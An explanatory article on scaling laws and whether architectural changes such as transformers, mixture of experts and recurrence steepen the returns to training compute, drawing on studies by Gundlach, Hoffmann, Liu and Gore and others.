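# Architecture and returns to scale: long context, variable-depth computation and external memory

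## What does it mean for an architecture to steepen returns to scale?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and developers have improved these models largely by using more computing power. The improvement is regular enough to forecast. When researchers plot a model's prediction error against the computing power used to build it, the points lie close to a smooth curve described by a short formula called a scaling law. "Returns to scale" refers to the steepness of that curve, meaning how much the error falls when computing power increases ten or a hundred times.

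A model's architecture is the set of calculations it performs, their order, and where it stores information. A better architecture may make every budget go further by the same factor, such as twice as far. Or it may increase the gain from each addition to the budget, so that its advantage grows as the budget does. Researchers have mostly expected the fixed factor. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) call that expectation the conventional wisdom and dispute it in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. The best-known candidate for an exception is the move from an older design, the LSTM, to today's transformer.

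Three architectural properties could plausibly steepen returns to scale. Persistent long context lets a model use a very long stretch of earlier text, or what it has retained from that text, to predict what comes next. Variable-depth computation lets it use more processing steps on harder words or problems. External memory lets it look up information, and in some designs store new information, instead of holding everything in the parameters fixed by training.

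### Terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Training shows the model a great deal of text and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Inference is the use of the finished model.

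A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list in two steps. The attention step compares the token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The feed-forward step then processes each token by itself. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Because attention compares each token with every earlier token, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

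A FLOP, the unit of computing work, is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOPs used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) adopt a common approximation: a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOPs per token to run and about 6N per token to train. Training on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND FLOPs. The formula leaves out the comparisons that attention makes. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting* that it may fail for models with contexts of 128,000 to a million tokens, where those comparisons are no longer a small part of the compute.

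It also matters which parameters N counts in a mixture of experts, a design that replaces the single feed-forward step with many parallel sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. If N counts only the active parameters, the formula gives roughly 10^25 FLOPs for training. A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters on every token would have needed about 33 times as much compute.

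Loss measures prediction error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text, averaged over the text and expressed in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. To the resulting losses they fitted the formula

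L = E + A N^(-α) + B D^(-β)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The term A N^(-α) is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B D^(-β) is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set their overall size. The loss above E is called the reducible loss.

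The fit is often called the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann's team built with it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered precise values for its constants from the source files of the Hoffmann paper: E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size and that much data, the formula gives 1.69 nats for the floor, 0.09 for the shortage of parameters and 0.14 for the shortage of data. The total loss of 1.92 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in seven.

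The formula has two inputs, but a developer usually starts from a single budget, C. Since C = 6ND, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens: the parameter term falls and the data term rises. The best split lies where a small shift in either direction gains exactly as much as it loses, which happens when αA N^(-α) = βB D^(-β). *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the solution in compact form:

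N = G (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Putting these values back into the law makes both error terms shrink with the same power of C. The two-variable surface collapses into one curve,

L(C) = E + K C^(-γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

and K is a single combined coefficient. For the Chinchilla constants γ is about 0.155. Ten times the compute then removes 30 percent of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes nearly 90 times the compute.

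This curve shows only the best result achievable with a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the familiar rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use will often train a smaller model on far more data, accepting a higher loss for the same training budget in exchange for a model that takes less compute to run.

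### Coefficient, exponent and floor

A new architecture can improve the curve by lowering K, raising γ or lowering E. Researchers compare these improvements by how much compute they save. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as the function f(C) for which the new method, trained with compute C/f(C), matches the old method trained with C. If f(C) is 2, the new method needs half the compute. Defining the gain as a function of C allows it to vary with scale.

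Suppose an old method has a reducible loss of x^(-0.15), where x is compute relative to some reference run. Under the Chinchilla law as Gundlach and colleagues write it, reducible loss equals one nat at about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs, so x = 1 can represent a run of that size and x = 1,000,000 a run near the present frontier.

A method with a lower coefficient might have a reducible loss of 0.9 x^(-0.15). With compute x/f, it matches the old method at compute x when 0.9 (x/f)^(-0.15) = x^(-0.15). The x cancels, leaving f = (1/0.9)^(1/0.15), which is about 2, so the method is worth a doubling of compute at every scale. A 10 percent cut in reducible loss is worth this much because the curve is so flat.

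A method with a higher exponent scales as x^(-0.18) rather than x^(-0.15). It matches the old method with 1/f of the compute, where (x/f)^(-0.18) = x^(-0.15), so f = x^(1/6). At the reference compute, x = 1, the new method needs as much compute as the old one. At a thousand times the reference it needs 1/3.2 as much, and at a million times it needs a tenth. At a thousandth of the reference it needs 3.2 times as much, so a laboratory that tested it only there would reject it.

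The third possibility is that an architecture lowers the floor, E. Gundlach and colleagues treat the floor as the inherent unpredictability of the data, which varies between datasets but not between models. That holds as long as the models see the same context. A token that looks random given the last page may be obvious given the last two hundred, so an architecture that uses more text for each prediction could in principle lower E. If E falls by 0.02 nats and the exponent stays at 0.15, the gain starts small and grows with scale.

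| New method | Gain at x = 1 | Gain at x = 1,000 | Gain at x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower coefficient: 0.9 x^(-0.15) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Higher exponent: x^(-0.18) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Floor lower by 0.02 nats, same exponent | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

A gain that grows with compute therefore doesn't prove that the exponent is higher, as the switch to Chinchilla's training recipe also shows. Before Chinchilla, many developers followed a recipe that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020, which put more of the budget into parameters and less into data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that switching to the Chinchilla split was worth a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 on the scale of Google's much larger PaLM. The gain more than doubled because the older recipe strayed further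 from the optimum as budgets rose, with no change to the architecture or the underlying law.

Conventions differ on whether to measure the gain at the old method's compute or the new method's. The table uses the old method's compute as x, consistent with the definition of f(C). At the new method's compute, the same exponents give gains of 4 and 16 instead of 3.2 and 10. In practice, this choice matters less than whether the gain is constant or grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a constant gain needs measuring only once, at any scale that takes little compute, whereas a gain that depends on scale needs measuring at many scales.

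### Four curves that share the word "scale"

So far "scale" has meant training compute. People also use the word for at least three other quantities, each with its own curve.

One is inference compute, which a model can use to write out intermediate reasoning, a chain of thought, before it answers. Its accuracy tends to rise with the amount it writes. With a larger thinking budget, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, reaches reasoning results comparable to those of the larger V4-Pro, but it still scores lower on tests of factual knowledge. The curve of accuracy against inference compute therefore depends on the kind of task.

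Another is the length of the context. Tokens late in a long document are often easier to predict than tokens near its start, because the model has more text to draw on, and one can plot loss against the number of preceding tokens. The last is accumulated experience. An agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, may keep records of its work and consult them later. The relevant curve then plots its success rate against the number of tasks it has already attempted.

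Steepening one of these curves need not affect the others. For example, notes that an agent writes after training cannot change the loss that the model reached in training. Researchers have also measured separate exponents for training and inference, though the clearest numbers come from recommendation systems rather than language models. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that truncating attention improved the exponent for training compute only slightly but multiplied the exponent for inference compute by 1.8.

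### How slopes mislead

Even with the curve settled, its slope is hard to measure, most basically because experiments use far less compute than the largest training runs. Schwethelm and colleagues' careful study of 116 training runs covers compute budgets that span a factor of about 50, up to 2 × 10^19 FLOPs. They also tested one pair of models at roughly 20 times that maximum. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOPs, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which is about five million times the maximum in the main experiment. Many other scaling studies are also small. Only 13 of the 51 scaling papers that Li and colleagues surveyed trained any model above 2 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far beyond the data a fitted law can be trusted.

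Fitting over a short range would be less of a problem if the floor, E, were known. But E can't be observed directly. It is estimated in the same fit as the exponent, so an error in one distorts the other. If a researcher sets the floor 0.14 nats too low for the earlier method with reducible loss x^(-0.18), a curve with an exponent of only 0.15 stays within 0.01 nats of the true curve between x = 1 and x = 50. At x = 1,000,000, however, the true curve is still 0.08 nats above the real floor, while the mistaken curve has almost reached it.

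Errors of this size occur. Gundlach and colleagues list published floors from 1.68 to 2.01 nats, although different datasets account for part of that spread. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the Chinchilla data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula. The floor E rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.285 to 0.366, mainly because the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. These changes raise the implied compute exponent γ from 0.155 to 0.178, which is most of the gap between the two exponents in the worked example, even though the refit used largely the same data and no new architecture.

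Better fitting software can reduce the uncertainty in extrapolated scaling laws, but only partly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the law to four sets of real scaling data in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Some of that spread reflects poor optimization, since the standard fits missed the best achievable score by 2 to 180 percent. But on synthetic data, two fits that both came within 1 percent of the best score still differed by a factor of 75.

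The exponent that fits a learning curve best may not predict best. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, trained an image classifier on growing amounts of data and found that exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 described its learning curve almost equally well when the floor was free to vary. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 better predicted the results for larger training sets that the fit had not included. They recommend, as does *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), holding back the largest budgets and judging a law by how well it predicts the results there. Comparisons between architectures may be somewhat safer than absolute forecasts, because both curves can share one floor. Gundlach and colleagues varied their floor over a reasonable range and report relatively little effect on their exponents.

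Tuning is a separate hazard because the best training settings change with model size. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Kaplan's team concluded in 2020 that data should grow more slowly than model size, while Hoffmann's team found that the two should grow about equally. Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), traced the conflict to how long the learning rate took to warm up, how well the experimenters tuned it, and whether they counted the FLOPs of the model's last layer.

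Uneven tuning can also create a false difference in slope between architectures. If a team retunes its new design at every size but leaves the baseline with settings chosen for small models, the baseline will fall further behind as it grows, and the new design will seem to have the better exponent. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate recipe for each architecture to guard against this, but no one can rule it out completely. Gundlach and colleagues concede that undiscovered "golden" settings for the older designs might narrow the gaps they measured or change the slopes.

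The comparison also depends on what is held equal. Schwethelm and colleagues studied looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times per token and so do more computation with fewer parameters. One of their models, with 410 million parameters and four passes through the loop, performs about as well as an ordinary model of 580 million. Looping is therefore clearly better at matched parameters, but the ordinary design is better at matched compute, because the looped model takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model of a billion parameters. Matching on total parameters has the opposite effect on a mixture of experts. It makes the model look wasteful, because most of its parameters are unused on any given token and add nothing to the FLOP count.

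## Has any change of architecture been shown to steepen the curve?

The change from the LSTM to the transformer is the best-documented case. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers called its state. Learned gates control how much of the old state to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. Everything the model retains from earlier text has to fit in that state. A transformer keeps a separate record of every token in its context, and its attention step can access any of these records directly.

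This gives some reason to expect a transformer to make better use of scale. A larger model trained on more text can learn weaker and longer-range regularities, but it can apply them only if the relevant details of the earlier text are still available, and a fixed-size state discards many of those details. An LSTM also has to learn the connection between two distant tokens through a long chain of state updates, whereas attention links them in one step. Neither argument shows how large the benefit would be, or that it would appear as a higher exponent rather than a lower coefficient or a lower floor.

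### The measured gap

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested innovations one by one at small scale and could account for less than a factor of 10. Gains that grow with compute could explain the difference.

The team looked for them by training three families of models on the same web text: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without four refinements made after 2017, and a single-layer LSTM. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each model was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio, so that no run stopped before it reached its most efficient point. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each family. It then took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOPs upward,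 subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the rest.

The fitted exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes 19 percent of the transformer's reducible loss but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 nats. Extended to the training budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, the fits give a compute gain of about 77 times, not far from the factor of 60 that Ho's team had attributed to the same transition.

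The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. The four refinements change the nonlinear function in the feed-forward step, the encoding of word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, and the learning-rate schedule. Taken literally, the small difference in exponent would make the refinements' combined advantage grow by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles. Gundlach and colleagues treat the refinements as a constant gain, and they conclude the same about the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates.

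Refinements also yield less in combination than their individual gains suggest. On a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, rescaling the numbers before each step instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer method of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer nonlinear function by 1.17. Forecasters usually multiply such figures. By that method, the modern transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM at the 3.4-nat threshold, but the fitted curves gave 7.9. The four refinements alone should have improved efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the fits gave 1.33.

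Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design suit one another, so that putting one old part into a modern model does more harm than replacing all the parts together. The size of the shortfall is unclear. When they read the gains from the individual training curves rather than the fitted lines, they got 5.9 instead of 7.9 and 2.7 instead of 1.33. By those figures, the combined gain from the four refinements is only modestly smaller than the product of their separate gains.

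### What these fits can support

The experiments cover a very small part of the curve. By the 6ND approximation, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOPs, ten times the compute at which the fit begins. The published constants imply that the gain rises from about 7 to about 14 within that range. The LSTM's fitted curve is at 2.9 nats at 10^17 FLOPs, so even the factor of 29 appears to require extending the curve slightly beyond the data. The estimates for 2023 budgets, around 10^22 FLOPs, extend the curve by five orders of magnitude.

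Small changes in slope matter a great deal over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total gain from all algorithms at 3,360-fold for 2023 budgets. When they widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The estimate also differs between versions of the paper, with the conference abstract giving 6,930.

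The models are unusual as well as small. Every model needs a table with one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. In the widest LSTM, that table holds about 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving little more than a million for the part that carries memory from token to token. The transformers grow deeper as they grow wider, from 2 layers to 16, while the LSTM always has one, so its exponent may apply only to this way of enlarging an LSTM. However, Gundlach and colleagues also tested a two-layer LSTM and found it worse at every size, with a lower exponent.

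Training conditions may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage. Following standard practice from 2017, the team propagated the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens, while the transformer's attention covered 128. The learning-rate sweeps stopped at a width of 256, so the widest LSTMs, which strongly affect the slope, used extrapolated learning rates. However, 128 tokens is a very short context, and a longer one might have favoured the transformer more.

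The fitted exponents barely depend on the assumed floor, because every model is more than 2 nats above it, but the refits that showed this used the same floor for all the architectures. The LSTM might have a higher floor because it cannot use some of the information in the text. A curve with the transformer's exponent, 0.093, and a floor about 0.87 nats higher stays within 0.01 nats of the published LSTM fit between 10^16 and 10^17 FLOPs. That difference in floors would be very large, and when the team let the floor vary, the estimate for each family was near 1.9. But a tenfold range of compute is too narrow to establish whether the exponent or the floor differs. The transformer's advantage grows with scale in both cases, so the evidence for a growing gain is considerably better than the evidence that the exponent changed.

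### Other tests of the same question

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the largest study of the subject before the transformer became dominant, found no effect of architecture on slope. The team trained models for translation, language, images and speech on growing shares of their datasets. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a different recurrent design all improved with the amount of text at almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066. In speech recognition, two systems with different structures shared an exponent of 0.299. Better designs lowered the curve without changing its slope. Some researchers, including Liu and Gore, still argue that something other than architecture fixes the exponent.

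This result is limited evidence about transformers because all the language models in the study were recurrent, so it never compared recurrence with a design built on attention alone. A second limitation is that its exponents relate error to data, not compute. The four-layer LSTM's parameter count had to grow as the 0.78 power of the data, compared with 0.69 for the two-layer version. If two designs gain equally from each additional word of data, the one whose parameter count must grow faster gains less from each additional FLOP.

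Droppo and Elibol (2021) made the first direct comparison on compute in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of audio in 23,000 hours of voice commands. The same irreducible loss fit both families. The remaining loss fell with compute with an exponent of 0.197 for the transformer and 0.167 for the LSTM, so halving it took 34 times the compute for the transformer and 64 times for the LSTM. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but Droppo and Elibol projected that the transformer would overtake it if the trends continued. Gundlach also found a higher exponent for the transformer, using different data and a different measure of error. The transformer's exponent was 39 percent higher than the LSTM's in Gundlach's fits, compared with 18 percent here.

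A newer recurrent design complicates the explanation. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process the tokens of a training text in parallel. Its 672 runs went up to 7 billion parameters and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, far larger than any in the Gundlach experiments. At the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, the exponents were 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM, and xLSTM had the lower loss at equal compute throughout. These exponents are smaller than Gundlach's partly because Beck and colleagues fitted them to the total loss without subtracting a floor. That method makes the curve look shallower for whichever design is closer to the floor, which may account for some of the difference between the transformer and xLSTM exponents.

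So recurrence alone doesn't seem to give a model a shallow curve. The xLSTM models alternate their memory layers with feed-forward layers, as transformers do, but a plain LSTM has none. The LSTM's lower exponent could come from its weak memory, the missing feed-forward layers, or the difficulty of stacking it deep. None of these experiments separates these possible causes. They support the claim that transformers scale better than the LSTMs of 2017, which is narrower than the claim that attention scales better than recurrence.

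### A growing gain with the same law

Switching from the recipe of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) to the Chinchilla split also brings a gain that grows with compute (C), without any change of architecture. To trace the source of that gain, Gundlach and colleagues write the older recipe as a formula in which parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. They then insert both quantities into the Chinchilla law, which they assume is true.

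Under this recipe, the extra loss from too few parameters shrinks quickly, as C^(-0.25), but the extra loss from too little data shrinks only as C^(-0.076). Around 10^19 FLOPs the two terms are of similar size and the recipe is almost optimal. As compute grows, the data term becomes much the larger, and adding parameters does little to reduce it. The Chinchilla split keeps the two terms in balance, so both fall as about C^(-0.154) with the rounded constants that Gundlach's team uses. These formulas give the following figures, where the gain is the compute saved by switching to the Chinchilla split.

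| Training budget | Kaplan split | Chinchilla split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOPs | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2 |
| 10^22 FLOPs | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4 |
| 10^24 FLOPs | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4.0 trillion tokens | 18 |

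The exponents α and β, the coefficients and the floor are the same in both columns. A researcher who plotted loss against compute for developers following each recipe would still see two different slopes and might credit the steeper one to the model's design. The size of the gain depends on how strictly one applies the older recipe. Ho's factor of 4 for a model on PaLM's scale is well below the 18 in the table, and Gundlach and colleagues note that, for many historical models, nobody knows which recipe the developers followed.

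### Does the gain from mixture of experts grow?

If the slope improved once with the transformer, it may have improved again since. The main candidate is mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test it, because such models are hard to train well at very small scale. They counted it instead as a constant factor of 2, taken from other studies. Several direct measurements now suggest the factor isn't constant.

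The gain from mixtures disappears in the smallest models. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,000 training runs to compare mixtures with ordinary "dense" models at the same compute per token. With 10 or 20 million active parameters, no mixture beat the dense model. From 50 million upward, even poorly configured mixtures often did. When the team trained the small models on 5 to 20 times as much data, the small models' results came to resemble those of the 50-million models, which suggests that the cause is the total training budget rather than the model's size. All of Gundlach's models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and mixtures might well have shown no benefit at that size.

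At larger budgets, Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained over 300 models and found that the advantage over dense models grew with compute at every level of sparsity they tested. For a model that activates about 3 percent of its experts, their constants imply that each tenfold increase in compute raises the advantage by roughly a quarter. They predicted a more than sevenfold advantage at 10^22 FLOPs and tested this by training a mixture with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture reached a slightly lower loss with about one-seventh of the compute.

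Comparing that pair of models confirms the size of the gain at one scale but can't show that it grows. The evidence for growth comes from the smaller runs, at budgets up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. Tian and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor, which makes long extrapolations unreliable. But this shouldn't have created the trend, because leaving out the floor tends to make the better design's curve look shallower than it is, so a constant gain would appear to shrink.

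Clark and colleagues (2022) had concluded the opposite, that mixtures lose their advantage above a certain size. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, offer a way to reconcile the results. Clark's team had kept the amount of training data fixed as the models grew. Under that condition, the benefit of extra experts shrinks with model size, but for a model of fixed size it increases with the amount of data. Developers who follow the Chinchilla recipe increase both model size and data. Using a law fitted to more than 280 runs, Ludziejewski and colleagues find that the savings in this case grow with the compute budget and the number of experts. In their formula, the exponents for parameters and data vary with the number of experts, but the floor on loss is the same for all models.

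The theory is less settled. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants and leave the exponents unchanged. The measured gains also differ. Forethought compares Tian's factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOPs with another study's factor of 20 at 10^20, and concludes that the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. A gain that grows by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute would still matter at the frontier, but that is much slower than the near-doubling in Gundlach's fits for the transformer over the LSTM.

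### Progress that depends on compute

For 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues divide their total gain of 3,360 into a factor of 352 for moving from LSTMs to transformers trained on Kaplan's recipe, 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else, including mixture of experts. The first two changes, the ones whose gains grow with compute, account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. This share is more robust than the total, and the two changes still account for most of the progress in all their sensitivity tests.

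The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. Better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or an error in the exponents could each explain the gap. Part of the gap may also be illusory because, according to a critique that Gundlach and colleagues cite, selection bias inflated the 22,000 about tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the period for someone training at 10^16 FLOPs, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

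If most gains grow with compute, a rate of "algorithmic progress" is meaningful only relative to a named model. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. If mixture-of-experts transformers of a single design were trained with those growing budgets, their efficiency would rise by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but it wouldn't rise relative to a dense transformer, assuming the constant factor of 2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, gives a similar example in which developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then change only the compute budget. The usual method of estimation could still show a tenfold algorithmic improvement by 2025.

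The post estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have been worth less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or roughly 30 percent a year. It tests this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 for about one six-hundredth of the training cost. It tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to the learning algorithm and 2.5 to more efficient use of the chips. These are guesses by a self-described non-expert, but they show how training costs can fall sharply with only modest progress in architecture.

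Much of the interest in this question comes from forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough for capabilities to surge without more hardware. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the largest past advances showed their value only with large amounts of compute, so a fixed stock of chips would slow such an explosion. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even as frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

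Gundlach's figures partly support Davidson. The transformer was already about 7 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^16 FLOPs, so a laboratory didn't need a large run to notice the advantage. But a small run would not have shown how far it would grow. Droppo and Elibol's speech models are a more worrying example, because the design with the better slope performed worse at small sizes.

Forethought is more cautious and thinks that dependence on scale could support either side of the argument about a software explosion. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's estimates, it calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute rose historically, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOPs. Even that slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to the transformer. This could mean that progress on fixed hardware will be slow. But if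 each new level of compute makes new algorithms worthwhile, we can infer little from the past about how many remain to be found at the next level, and a software explosion that began after compute had grown further might have more of them to find.

It is more definite about policy. Some proposals would cap the size of training runs and also restrict research on algorithms, because they assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If much of that fall came from rising budgets, a cap alone would remain effective for longer than its designers expect. Slowing the discovery of new algorithms while budgets keep growing looks harder for governments. At a large enough scale, even a poor implementation of a better-scaling design outperforms a well-tuned older one, so the discovery is hard to miss.

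Forethought cautions that these measurements concern pretraining loss, while users care about whether a model can do a task. Much of the recent improvement in tasks has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a later stage of training that rewards a model for correct solutions. Forethought suspects that this method also works better at larger scale, because a model has to solve some problems before it can be rewarded. But no one has measured how the gain from this method varies with compute, and the earlier stages of training make a clean experiment hard to design.

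## Are scaling exponents fixed by something other than architecture?

We can investigate whether architecture changes the scaling exponent by comparing designs or by asking why loss follows a power law at all. Whatever produces the power law should also set its exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of today's language models come from a few general properties that nearly all designs share. On this view, a new architecture or a better dataset changes the coefficients but not the exponents. Liu and Gore take the term "universality" from physics, where very different systems can follow power laws with the same exponents.

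Their formula splits the reducible loss into three parts:

L = c_τ τ^(-1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all updates. The width m is the number of values used to represent each token, and the depth ℓ is the number of layers. L₀ is the loss floor, written E in the Chinchilla law. The three coefficients depend on the architecture and data.

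### Training time and the softmax

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. A token gets a probability near 1 only if its score exceeds all the others by a wide margin. In real text the next token is often almost certain, so the model often has to produce such a margin.

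*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent from this need for large scores. Suppose a model already ranks the tokens correctly, but the spread of its scores, β, is still too small. It is then confident where one token has a clear lead and unsure where two are close. As β grows, the model is unsure in fewer cases, and the excess loss falls as 1/β. The gradient, the slope training follows to adjust β, therefore shrinks as 1/β². If β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β², then β³ grows in proportion to training time τ, so β grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(-1/3). Halving this part of the loss requires doubling β, which takes eight times as much training.

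The derivation's only assumption about the data is that the correct distributions are sharply peaked. In tests on a one-layer network that learned to copy another network's outputs, peaked targets gave an exponent near 1/3, while flat targets gave a much faster, roughly exponential decline. Adding layers or switching to handwritten digit recognition left the exponent at 1/3. Language seems peaked enough for the result to apply, because randomly drawn scores would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to match the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 nats, and the power law should begin at a standard deviation of around 4.55.

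The theory treats training as a smooth descent, without the noise that comes from small batches of data. Its derivation also doesn't cover what happened in the Pythia models, an openly published family, where the spread of scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling with the same exponent. The 1/3 law should end once a model's scores come close to the ideal ones, after which the loss should fall faster.

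A different output layer might not be enough to avoid the one-third scaling law, because attention also uses a softmax to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. According to *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), every softmax that has to learn a peaked distribution can add its own τ^(-1/3) term to the loss.

### Width and depth

A model represents each token as a list of m numbers, but it has to represent many more than m features, such as topics, grammatical roles and facts. It therefore stores the features as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so interference between features and the loss it causes both shrink as 1/m.

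The data affect the exponent more when features overlap weakly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) considers a model that gives each of the most common features its own dimension and ignores the rest. Its loss is the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of the feature of rank i is proportional to i^(-a), the loss falls roughly as m^(-(a-1)), where m is the number of dimensions, so the exponent depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall in the data. Liu and Gore's fixed exponent requires strong superposition, which they take to be normal for language models.

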